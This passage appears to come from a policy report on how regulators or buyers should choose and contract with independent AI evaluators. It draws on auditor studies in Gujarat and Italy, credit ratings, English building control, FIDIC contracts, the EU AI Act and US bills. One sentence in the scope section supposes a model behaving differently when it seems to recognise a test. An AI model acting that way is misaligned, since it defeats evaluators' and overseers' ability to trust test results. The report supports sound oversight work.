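Assigned auditors still reported some false readings. They placed 39 per cent of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

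The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Honest reports had little effect on the other plants, probably because they had less reason to fear the regulator. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in under 10 per cent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent.

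Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They caution that the figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate selection

In the new system, every plant's auditor was randomly assigned, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, back-checked and, later, paid for accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Assignment alone might have achieved very little.

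The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors had received higher fees with no back-checks, plants could have bribed them as before. If plants had kept their choice of auditor, auditors known for leniency would have won business despite the back-checks. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to take the measurements.

The researchers could examine only pay for accuracy separately from the other changes, because it did not begin until the second year. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the researchers did not randomise the timing. But it suggests that assigned auditors on a flat fee were still understating pollution in the first year, possibly because they had little reason to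 work hard even though they no longer needed to please the plant.

### Auditors drawn by lot in Italy

A reform in Italy changed fewer things at once, so it is a cleaner test of selection. Outside accountants must certify the budget of every Italian municipality. They also advise the municipality on matters such as tax collection and check that it follows national fiscal rules. Until the reform, the municipal council chose these auditors for three-year terms and could reappoint them. The mayor always has a majority on the council, so in practice the mayor chose them.

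In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a lottery. A local office of the interior ministry now draws three names by computer for each post, and the municipality must appoint the first person who is eligible and accepts. The auditors' duties and the national rules on their pay stayed the same, and the municipality still pays them.

Each municipality switched to a randomly drawn auditor when its current auditor's term ended, between December 2012 and 2015. Mayors could not change these dates. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses these dates to compare municipalities that already had a randomly drawn auditor with those that did not yet have one, in a sample of 5,603 municipalities.

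The lottery broke many personal ties. Before the reform, nearly a third of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 7 per cent shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to about 1 per cent. The share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57 to 1 per cent.

After a randomly drawn auditor arrived, a municipality's net surplus rose by about €16 per resident, or 8 per cent, and its debt repayments rose by a similar percentage. Municipalities did not cut spending, but their revenue from property tax on homes other than the owner's main residence rose by more than 20 per cent, while tax rates hardly changed. This increase was larger where owners had left more buildings undeclared, and Vannutelli concludes from this that mayors were pursuing tax evaders they had previously tolerated. The effect on debt repayments was about four times as large in municipalities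 where police had investigated corruption.

Even this reform changed more than who chose the auditor. It also practically ended reappointment and brought in many newcomers. About 60 per cent of the accountants on the lottery list had never audited a municipality. In municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents, these newcomers account for essentially all of the improvement in finances. But finances also improved in larger municipalities, where the law allows only auditors with previous municipal experience, so newcomers cannot fully explain the improvement.

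The hope of reappointment seems to have mattered too. The reform had a stronger effect where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still get a second, though Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive. The finding is consistent with the worry about AI evaluators that depend on a developer to invite them back.

### A conflicting study of the same reform

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the Italian lottery and found the opposite result. Reported budget surpluses fell by €34–42 per resident, and municipalities failed slightly more of the official tests of financial health. They still consider the reform a success because they think the new auditors stopped municipalities from hiding bad figures.

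They tested this using Benford's law, a pattern in which far more numbers in genuine accounts begin with a 1 than with a 9. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to the pattern, which suggests less manipulation. Accounts across the country as a whole showed no such change.

Vannutelli thinks the two studies differ mainly because Barone and colleagues included regions that were exempt from the reform and set their own fiscal rules. Barone and colleagues' breakdown of their result gives this some support. They used three definitions of when a municipality counts as having a randomly drawn auditor. Under one, comparing only municipalities that switched at different times shows a rise in surpluses of about €13 per resident, and the overall fall comes from comparisons with municipalities that never switched. Under the other two, both comparisons show a fall, but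 it is much smaller in the first. In municipalities with more than 15,000 residents, they found that surpluses rose by €23–36 per resident, although these municipalities also failed more of the official tests.

Vannutelli's comparison is more convincing because all its municipalities went through the same reform and differed only in when it reached them. The increase in property tax actually collected is also hard to explain as a change in bookkeeping. But nobody rechecked the Italian auditors' work the way engineering colleges rechecked auditors' work in Gujarat. Without such checks, a larger surplus could mean healthier finances or a more lenient audit, and a smaller one could mean worse finances or more honest accounts. The two teams could therefore both claim that the lottery worked, even though they disagreed about whether surpluses had risen or fallen.

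### What assigned auditors may do worse

One objection to assignment is that an outsider knows less about the organisation. After Italy began assigning auditors to municipalities, the average journey from the auditor's home town rose from 17 minutes to more than an hour. About a fifth of the accountants drawn first turned the job down, and distance was the best predictor of a refusal. The refusals caused little disruption, since fewer than 3 per cent of municipalities needed a second draw.

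Distance does not seem to have made the audits less effective. Vannutelli found larger improvements where the auditor happened to live at least an hour away, so losing local knowledge probably mattered less than losing local friendships. In a newer version of the study, Vannutelli reports that the improvements increased with the auditors' expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and having good information. The newcomers had never audited a municipality, but they had about as many years in accountancy as the existing auditors. A lottery that brought in people without basic accounting skills might have had much worse results.

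Duflo and colleagues point out that a pollution auditor can measure a chimney on the first visit, but a financial auditor may need a long time to understand a company's books. They suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of time or money.

They also point out that letting clients choose their auditors can reward good work. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A lottery with a flat fee removes this reward along with the reward for leniency, so whoever runs it needs another way to encourage careful work.

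Assignment can also be hard to sustain politically. In December 2019, large Italian municipalities negotiated with the national government and won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

### The American proposal to assign credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing the business. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared two teams at a single agency, one that rated new securities and one that monitored existing ones. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning business, was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

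Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, was meant to address this conflict. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study a system for assigning rating agencies to new structured finance products, such as mortgage-backed securities. The SEC then had to set up a system that prevented issuers from choosing the agency, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate" for the public interest or investors.

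The SEC's study came out in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered assigning rating agencies, changing an existing SEC rule on conflicts of interest, and paying agencies in other ways. The existing rule is relevant to AI because it is meant to let other agencies see the information an issuer gives the agency it hired. That access resembles attendance on a building site.

The study recommended a roundtable as the next step but, as Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes, made no definitive recommendations. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013, but its main package of new rules for rating agencies, in 2014, did not include an assignment system. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether assigned agencies would have given more accurate ratings. The episode suggests that a legislature that wants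 assigned evaluators should require them by law, because a regulator with discretion may never introduce them.

### Building control in England

Developers in England used to choose whether the local council or a private inspector checked their plans and construction work against the building regulations, and they paid a fee to whichever they chose. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in 2017, a government-commissioned review by the engineer Judith Hackitt criticised this arrangement because it gave inspectors a commercial reason to keep developers happy.

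The Building Safety Act 2022 removed the choice of who approves higher-risk buildings, which are mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Howard Kennedy's *The BSR unacceptable delays or are matters improving* explains that the Act created a Building Safety Regulator, which must approve the design before construction can start. The industry calls this approval gateway 2. Gateway 3 is a further approval required before anyone can move in.

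The early results were poor. Gardiner reported in *What the delays at the Building Safety Regulator mean for high-rise development* that the gateways were adding up to 18 months to construction programmes. Johnson and Bool, in *Unpacking the Building Safety Regulator reforms that aim to unlock high-rise delays*, give the legal time limit for decisions on work to existing higher-risk buildings as eight weeks. But in November 2025 the regulator was taking 44 weeks over remediation (repairs to make existing buildings safe) and approving only 32 per cent of applications. The delays therefore affected some of the work that the Act's supporters most wanted finished.

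The last gateway also caused problems. Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* describes reports of nearly 5,600 homes standing empty while their developers waited for approval.

The government announced reforms in June 2025, and the Building Safety Regulator set up an Innovation Unit that August. Decisions have since become much faster. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the regulator approved 92 per cent of gateway 2 applications, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). The median approval time was 20 weeks for new buildings and conversions. Remediation still took a median of 32 weeks, partly because the regulator was clearing old and complicated cases.

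These figures do not measure whether the new system makes buildings safer. The rise in approvals might come from better applications, clearer guidance or a less demanding regulator. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50 per cent faster than poor ones, so applicants cause some of the delay.

A single public body also cannot turn away applicants when it is busy. Developers hurried to apply before a new building levy took effect on 1 October 2026, and applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to 6 in October. In a market with several inspectors, some of that work could have gone to firms with time to spare. England removed the developer's choice by giving the whole job to one regulator. The Gujarat experiment and the Italian reform also removed the choice, but they kept many auditors. The delays therefore count against relying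 on one understaffed body much more than they count against assignment in general.

### How far these results apply to AI

The Indian and Italian studies make it plausible that AI evaluators would report more frankly if developers did not choose them, but how much more is hard to predict. Auditors in Gujarat were inventing measurements, and the Italian lottery helped most where auditors had been closest to the people they audited. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results. Developers are more likely to influence what evaluators examine and how they word their findings. If that influence is small, assigning evaluators will improve reporting less than assigning auditors did in Gujarat.

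A bigger difficulty is that AI evaluators have no standard test comparable to a chimney reading. The engineering colleges could catch a dishonest auditor because both used the same standard method on the same chimney. Two competent AI evaluators can test the same model for the same dangerous ability and get different answers because one wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent more time. A client comparing their reports could not easily tell whether one evaluator was biased, unskilled or short of time. Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be risky, since the client would first have to decide which answer was right.

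A second evaluator could still back-check some results by rerunning a fixed set of tests on the same version of a model, provided the developer kept that version available and unchanged. This would catch invented or carelessly recorded results, but it would not settle whether the tests were the right ones, or whether a company's safety practices are good enough, which is a matter of judgement.

Duflo and colleagues mention another approach from economic theory, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have someone plant a known flaw in a test copy of a model and count how many evaluators find it. This would measure skill and effort without an agreed standard for every real risk, although evaluators might be better at finding planted flaws than ones that arise naturally.

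Another constraint is that only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. By comparison, the Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and about 22,000 accountants joined the Italian list. A lottery among so few AI evaluators would often pick one that lacked the right expertise or had no staff free, and developers might then face queues like those in England. Longer assignments would at least let an evaluator reuse what it learned about a developer's systems.

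Neither study tested what happens when an assigned auditor needs a lot of help from the organisation it is auditing. Pollution auditors in Gujarat spent about a day at the plant on each visit and took the samples themselves. Italian auditors had a legal right to see a municipality's documents and carry out inspections. An AI evaluator may need weeks of access to a model, as well as computing power and explanations from the developer's staff. A developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator could provide these slowly or incompletely, and the evaluator's independence would then be of limited use.

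## How a regulator or buyer would select the evaluator

The European Union already has a procedure for a regulator to choose an outside evaluator for an AI model. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate large-scale risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how the Commission finds these experts and what it must check about them. A buyer has no comparable rules to follow, but could copy much of the procedure.

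### Selection under the EU rules

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to appoint an expert. The standard one is a public call for expressions of interest that states the selection criteria. The Commission may also use such a call to set up a standing list, and can then appoint people from the list without another selection procedure. This lets it do the slow work of vetting before it has concerns about any particular model.

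It can also skip the call and appoint a member of its scientific panel, a group of experts who advise on enforcing the AI Act, or it can use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Procurement takes longer than picking a name from a list, but it probably suits a big job better, such as one that needs a team and its own secure laboratory.

Whichever route it takes, the Commission must assess the expert's independence from AI developers. Article 3 lists what it has to take into account:

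- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission
- any contracts between the expert and the developer concerned, or any other developer, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model in early 2027, it would probably have to weigh METR's agreement with OpenAI for the 2026 investigation, including the free credits, but it could still appoint METR.

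The reference to "any other provider" (the EU's word for a developer) is useful because an evaluator can be biased against a company as well as towards it. An evaluator that earns most of its income from Google might be tempted to treat OpenAI harshly, and OpenAI would have good reason not to want it looking through unreleased models.

It is less clear why earlier work for the Commission is on the list. An expert who has evaluated the same developer several times may have grown close to its staff or come to rely on the Commission for work. The regulation does not specify which of these the Commission should look for, or whether experience might count in an expert's favour.

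Each expert must also declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. Article 3 doesn't restrict what the expert does afterwards, so an expert could finish a report on a developer and then take a job there. The same regulation is stricter about outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read the Commission's files in a case that could lead to a fine. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. A similar rule for evaluators would be easy to add, and it would address the influence of a possible future job with the developer, which no method of selection can remove.

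The last check is on security, because an evaluator may handle trade secrets or even a copy of the model, which makes it a target for thieves. Experts must commit to keeping what they receive confidential, and before appointing them the Commission must assess whether they have suitable security protocols or "access to" them. The words "access to" should help academics who know a lot about testing models but have no secure computing facility of their own.

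### The pool of experts so far

Since the summer, the Commission has had experts it could appoint directly. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), dated 1 June, describes a scientific panel of 60 members who serve two-year terms and have backgrounds in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. It describes the panel's role as advisory and does not mention anyone being assigned to a particular model. To use panel members as evaluators, the Commission has to appoint them separately.

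The panel can formally alert the Commission to a model it thinks poses a systemic risk, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. Article 4 does not stop the Commission from appointing a panel member who supported the alert to carry it out. That person would know the issue well but might want to be proved right, so it would be wiser to choose someone else.

Europe also has a system in which developers hire evaluators themselves. The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models provides for outside evaluation, and in June the European Commission's AI Office was still collecting views on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), for a workshop on the subject, explicitly excludes the experts the Commission appoints.

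Many of the same organisations are likely to be candidates for both kinds of work. An evaluator that has recently tested a model for its developer under the code will have to explain that contract when the Commission considers appointing it. The more the code leads developers to hire outside evaluators, the fewer experienced ones will be free of such ties.

### Four ways to choose among qualified evaluators

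Article 4 sets no rule for how the Commission chooses between several suitable candidates on its list. The Commission could decide case by case, take them in turn or draw lots. Outside the EU procedure, the client could instead draw up a shortlist and let the developer pick from it.

| Method | Who makes the final choice | Influence it removes | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's discretion | Regulator | The developer's power to choose a lenient evaluator | The regulator's preferences, and lobbying of the regulator |
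| Rotation in a fixed order | Nobody, once the order is set | Long relationships and the hope of reappointment | The developer knows who is coming and can court them early |
| Lottery among qualified evaluators | Chance | Both the developer's and the regulator's choice in each case | The power to decide who qualifies for the draw |
| Client's shortlist | Developer | The developer's power to choose an unqualified or conflicted evaluator | The developer's power to choose the most lenient name on the list |

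**Discretion**, where the regulator chooses the evaluator for each job, is the best method for matching skills to the work. If a new model seems unusually good at hacking, the regulator can pick an evaluator that specialises in cyberattacks. But evaluators will then want to please the regulator. This is better than wanting to please the developer if the regulator mainly wants accurate reports, but it is little improvement if the regulator already favours a particular conclusion.

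**Rotation** prevents an evaluator and a developer from getting too comfortable with each other, but it does little if the developer chooses each successor. The Gujarat factories had to change audit firms after three years, but they chose the new firms themselves, and many of their audits were still badly wrong. For AI, someone other than the developer would need to set the order of rotation, and terms would need to be long enough for evaluators to learn how a developer's systems work.

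**A lottery**, like a fixed rotation, prevents either side from choosing the evaluator for a particular case. It also stops the developer from knowing far in advance who the evaluator will be. An evaluator that writes a harsh report is as likely to be drawn next time as one that writes a kind report. The Italian municipalities show that a lottery can work on a large scale, but AI has far fewer evaluators. If only three of the eight evaluators on a list can test for hacking ability, and one of those is excluded because it has just worked for the developer, the other two each have an equal chance of being drawn, and everyone can guess what each would be like.

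**A shortlist** is the easiest option for developers to accept, but it lets them choose the most lenient evaluator on it. If evaluators' strictness were spread evenly from 0 to 100, and developers knew roughly where each one stood, an evaluator picked at random would score 50 on average. If the client shortlisted three at random and the developer chose the most lenient, the average would fall to 25. With five on the list, it would fall to about 17. A longer list therefore leads to a more lenient evaluator, even though it looks more generous and competitive.

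A client can limit the damage by setting a high standard for the list. If it admits only evaluators that score at least 60, the most lenient of three will average 70, compared with 80 for one chosen at random. So a short list with a high standard may be good enough, but a long list of every evaluator that meets some minimum is not very different from letting the developer choose freely.

A regulator could also combine these methods. It could vet applicants for a standing list, exclude those without the right skills or with close ties to the developer, and draw lots among the rest. The EU regulation seems to allow this. If only one suitable candidate remains, the regulator would have to appoint it by name and should publish its reasons.

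### The developer's right to object

Construction contracts give a main contractor real protection against a bad nomination. Under FIDIC's 2010 conditions, the contractor does not have to employ a nominated subcontractor if it raises a reasonable objection. It must notify the Engineer as soon as practicable and give details. The clause lists some objections that automatically count as reasonable:

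- there is reason to believe that the firm lacks competence, resources or financial strength
- the firm refuses to cover the contractor's losses from its negligence
- the firm refuses to take on the obligations that the contractor needs from it to meet its own obligations to the client

The client can overcome an objection on these grounds by agreeing in writing to bear the consequences itself.

In the EU procedure, a developer cannot refuse an expert whom the Commission has appointed, but may submit "reasoned observations" about the expert. These must concern the AI Act's criteria for experts, which are expertise, independence from developers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. Article 3 sets no deadline for observations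 and does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers them.

The Commission may also end an appointment because of a material change that casts serious doubt on the expert's independence or a failure to keep confidential information secure. Displeasure at the findings is not a stated ground for either the developer or the Commission.

The difference between FIDIC and the EU rules mostly makes sense. A main contractor has to answer for a nominated firm's mistakes, so forcing an incompetent firm on it would be unfair, whereas an AI developer does not have to answer for the evaluator's work. The EU rule is much closer to another part of FIDIC, which lets the contractor object to a replacement Engineer but only requires the client to consider the objection fairly. That part is a more suitable precedent for someone whose job is to judge the contractor.

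A stronger right to object would also be easy to abuse. With so few evaluators, a developer could exclude every strict one with two or three successful objections, or delay the evaluation until after a release with a series of unsuccessful ones.

Still, developers will sometimes know about a problem that the regulator has missed. For example, the evaluator's lead tester may be negotiating for a job at a competitor, or the evaluator may have leaked another company's data. The EU rule lets a developer raise such problems only after the Commission has appointed the expert, when a change is disruptive. It would be better for the client to announce its intended choice, allow perhaps ten working days for objections on a few specified grounds, and then decide. The evaluator could use that time to prepare. If there is a serious security concern, the client could also follow FIDIC and agree to cover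 the losses from a leak.

### Too few evaluators without ties to developers

The most practical objection to client selection is that there may be very few evaluators to choose from. The people who know how to test the most capable models have mostly learned by working for or alongside developers.

*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on standards for AI auditors, quotes a letter in which four business and technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and resources for complex audits. The associations were opposing a companion bill on AI auditors, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but there is little doubt that it exists. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who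 may carry out audits and to what standard.

Demand is also likely to rise sharply. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, although Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Unless the companies turn to newcomers such as large accountancy firms, many of the experienced evaluators could soon have a contract with at least one developer. Those contracts would fall within the EU's 12-month period for most of 2027.

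The number of evaluators a regulator can choose from depends on how strictly it excludes those with ties to developers. Suppose eight capable organisations have each worked for three of the six leading developers in the past year. A regulator that excludes those with ties to the developer under evaluation has four candidates left on average, but one that excludes those with ties to any developer has none. The Commission's duty to weigh such ties, without an outright ban, looks sensible in these conditions. A ban on recent paid work for the same developer would probably also leave enough candidates, and it would be harder to relax under pressure.

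The supply of evaluators should also respond to demand. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, calls for standards for evaluators, possibly a licensing system, and public or pooled funding, including for organisations that want to become evaluators. Developers would still engage the evaluator under this framework, but such funding would be at least as useful to a regulator that chooses the evaluator, because new organisations could gain experience without first winning work from a developer.

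### Licensed verifiers and government evaluators in the United States

Two of the main federal proposals, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, would try to create a supply of acceptable evaluators by licensing independent verification organisations. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks one of the licensed organisations, so it is a shortlist system in which the government writes the list.

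Under the House of Representatives bill, the government would vet the firms. They would have to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for independence from the industry. Applicants would have to describe the qualifications of the people doing the work and name any subcontractors. A firm would lose its licence if a material change compromised its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

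The bill requires proof of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which sounds stricter than the EU's list of factors to weigh. But this cannot mean that a firm earns nothing from the industry if developers will be its customers. Regulations would have to define the term, and they could require less than the EU does.

The choice of verifier could matter even more under the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. With a release at stake, a developer that could choose its verifier would have a strong incentive to find a lenient one.

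The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act takes a different approach. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December.

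As Hashim and colleagues explain, the draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

| Arrangement | Who decides which evaluators are acceptable | Who chooses the one for a particular developer | Closest construction equivalent |
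|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Domestic subcontractor |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Government, through licences | Developer | Named subcontractor |
| EU evaluation by appointed experts | European Commission | European Commission | Direct contractor |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government | The client's own inspectors |

If the evaluators are government employees, the government selects them largely by hiring and posting staff. The developer has no say, and no evaluator has to win the next contract. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may start to share its views, and the company may be able to offer them much better pay. Moving them between companies every year or two would help with the first problem but not the second.

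The case for government evaluators rests partly on how few frontier developers there are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed policy framework, puts the number at about five and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also warns that the result depends on staffing. Under the framework, a government centre must evaluate each model before release, but the developer can go ahead if the centre misses a deadline, so an understaffed centre would let models through unexamined.

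*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private firms. It argues that nobody yet knows how to tell when a model has been tested enough, so the science has to develop quickly, and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent needed.

This is a good reason to have several private evaluators, but not to let developers choose among them. If developers chose, a verifier would have only about five possible customers and could hardly afford to lose one. A government that appointed private evaluators could still draw new people into the field, and the evaluators would have to satisfy the government rather than the developers.

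### Regulators that lack expertise or face political pressure

A regulator that does not understand AI testing may choose a poor evaluator. It might be impressed by a well-known name or a polished application, or write selection criteria that reward years in business over skill. A developer is usually a better judge of who is competent, even if it has the wrong incentives.

Regulators can borrow expertise to choose an evaluator. The Commission could ask members of the scientific panel to help assess applicants, provided they were not applying themselves. The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. A regulator could also test applicants by planting flaws for them to find, which requires less judgement than comparing applications. The regulator would still need some capable staff of its own to choose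 the advisers and notice when they are wrong.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. Under the House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, appoints the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers. In California, SB 813 would create a seven-member commission to develop standards for auditors and procedures for suspending them. The governor would appoint five members, two of whom would have to come from businesses that develop or use AI. These arrangements are not unusual for public bodies, but they give companies and politicians a way to influence who counts as a qualified evaluator.

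An administration might press for a lenient evaluator when it regards a company as a national champion, and a hostile one when the company's leaders have criticised it. Developers' objections to government selection are therefore not always self-serving.

A lottery or a fixed rotation is the best protection here, because an official who cannot choose the evaluator cannot favour anyone. The official could still manipulate the list, but that is easier to see than favouritism in a single appointment, particularly if the criteria and the reasons for rejecting applicants are public. The EU's stated grounds for ending an appointment also offer some protection, but they would not help an expert whom the Commission quietly declined to reappoint.

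### Buyers that want the purchase to go through

Buyers have a more ordinary conflict of interest. By the time a hospital group commissions an evaluation of an AI system, its purchasing team may have spent a year choosing the system and promised savings to the board. A critical report would mean starting again, so the team may look for an evaluator that is quick, cheap and unlikely to cause trouble. Taking the choice away from the developer achieves almost nothing in this situation, because the developer wants the same kind of evaluator.

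The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A buyer that regrets a deal might want a damaging report so that it can cancel or negotiate a lower price.

The simplest remedy is for a buyer of AI to name the evaluator, or at least the method of choosing one, when it invites bids. A construction client similarly tells bidders in the tender documents that it intends to nominate a specialist. The AI buyer would not yet know which developer would win, so it would have less reason to want a particular result. The same evaluator could test every bidder's system, which would also make the reports easier to compare. The buyer has the most bargaining power at this stage, and developers that reject the terms can decline to bid.

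It also helps if someone outside the purchasing team chooses the evaluator. In a large organisation, this could be the internal audit department. A smaller buyer could take the next available name from a regulator's standing list, if the regulator publishes one, and avoid having to vet evaluators itself. Several buyers of the same system could also appoint one evaluator together, so that no single purchasing team controlled the choice.

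Governments can have both kinds of conflict, because they regulate AI companies and buy from them. A ministry that relies on a model has reasons to want a favorable report on it, so the officials who choose the evaluator should not be the ones who need the model.

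## The direct contract: instructions, payment and liability

When a regulator or buyer contracts directly with the evaluator, the developer loses control over the evaluator's work but also makes no promise to help with it.

### What the client gains

Under a direct contract, the client decides what the evaluator investigates. OpenAI's terms with METR ruled out any study of the fixes OpenAI planned, whereas a client could have made those fixes the main question. The drawback is that the developer usually knows better than the client where problems are likely to be. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, deals with this by consulting the firm first. According to the FCA Handbook's *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process* (2016), it normally discusses the scope, likely cost and choice of reviewer with a firm before finally deciding to order an outside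 review. The firm can point out a badly aimed question, but the FCA decides the scope.

A client commissioning an AI evaluation also needs a way to change the questions once work has begun. An evaluator testing a model's hacking ability might notice that the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. The evaluator could then ask the client for two more weeks to investigate, and the developer would have no say over the new question.

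The evaluator reports to the client, but the developer should also see a draft because it will notice factual mistakes and trade secrets that others would miss. The safest procedure is to send the same draft to the client and the developer on the same day and to take the developer's comments in writing. The client can then compare the draft with the final report and see which changes followed the developer's complaints.

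Publication is harder, because the client may also want to keep a report quiet. A buyer that has already installed a system, for example, might not want its faults known. A direct contract moves control over publication from the developer to the client, and the evaluator has a say only if the contract provides for it. A reasonable clause would let the evaluator publish its main conclusions after, say, 60 days, with redactions only for security, privacy and trade secrets. It would also let the evaluator publicly correct the client if the client misdescribed the findings.

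The client can also dismiss the evaluator. EU law limits the European Commission's grounds for doing so, but a buyer can propose any termination clause it likes. If the buyer could dismiss the evaluator at any time without paying, it could easily pressure the evaluator to soften a report. The buyer should at least owe the fee for work already done, and the evaluator should keep its right to publish.

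If the evaluator is careless, the client can sue for breach of contract and claim compensation. For example, if the evaluator tests last month's version of a model by mistake and reports that the new one is fine, the client should at least get its money back. Whether it can recover its other losses depends heavily on the wording of the contract.

### The missing contract with the developer

The disadvantage of a direct contract is that the evaluator has no contractual claim against the developer, because of privity, the same doctrine that stops a building client from suing a subcontractor. If a hospital group hires an evaluator and the developer refuses to provide the model, the evaluator may have a claim against the hospital group, if the group promised access. The group can force the developer to cooperate only if it has its own right to that cooperation.

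Jones (1985), in *Subcontractors*, an article for the Australian building industry, quotes an explanation of why construction clients usually avoid contracting with firms separately. With one main contractor, they get a single price and avoid the "complicated problem of delay and interference" between separately employed firms. A client with two contracts has to make them match. If the evaluator has promised to study the model's internals but the developer has promised only black-box access, the client won't get the study even if both keep their promises.

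There are three ways to bind the developer, and a client can combine them.

**A statutory duty** binds the developer without its consent. Section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, lets a financial regulator obtain a report on a firm from an outside expert, called a skilled person. The 2016 version, headed *Reports by skilled persons*, obliges the firm to give the expert "all such assistance as the appointed person may reasonably require". If the firm refuses, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction. The expert cannot go to court under this provision, so it must rely on the regulator to act.

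AI evaluation needs this open-ended wording as its default. Section 166 also covers anyone who provides or has provided services to the firm in relation to the matter under review. If a bank's lending system runs on an outside company's AI model, a skilled person reviewing that system could probably demand help from the model's developer. Enforcing this against a company with no presence in Britain might be difficult.

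**A clause in the purchase contract** can require the developer to assist whichever evaluator the buyer appoints. The buyer can enforce the clause, and under English law the evaluator may be able to as well. Gould explains that the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term was meant to benefit that outsider and the parties did not intend otherwise. Many standard construction contracts exclude the Act, so an AI buyer that borrowed their wording would need to check for this.

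The clause binds only the company that sells to the buyer. Many hospitals buy AI products from software firms that built them on another company's model. Such a firm can give the evaluator access to its own systems, but it cannot promise access to the model's weights unless the developer has granted it that right. Each contract in the chain needs a matching clause, because one missing clause is enough to stop the evaluator. Section 166 avoids this by putting the duty on suppliers directly.

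**A three-party access agreement**, signed by the client, developer and evaluator, gives each of them rights against the other two. The evaluator can claim the access it was promised, and the developer can sue over a leak. The agreement is also the natural place for security rules, deadlines for comments on drafts, and limits on redaction. All this is best written down at the start. Gould describes two building disputes, *Sydenhams* and *Brican*, in which a subcontractor had to go to court to establish that its dealings with the client amounted to a contract.

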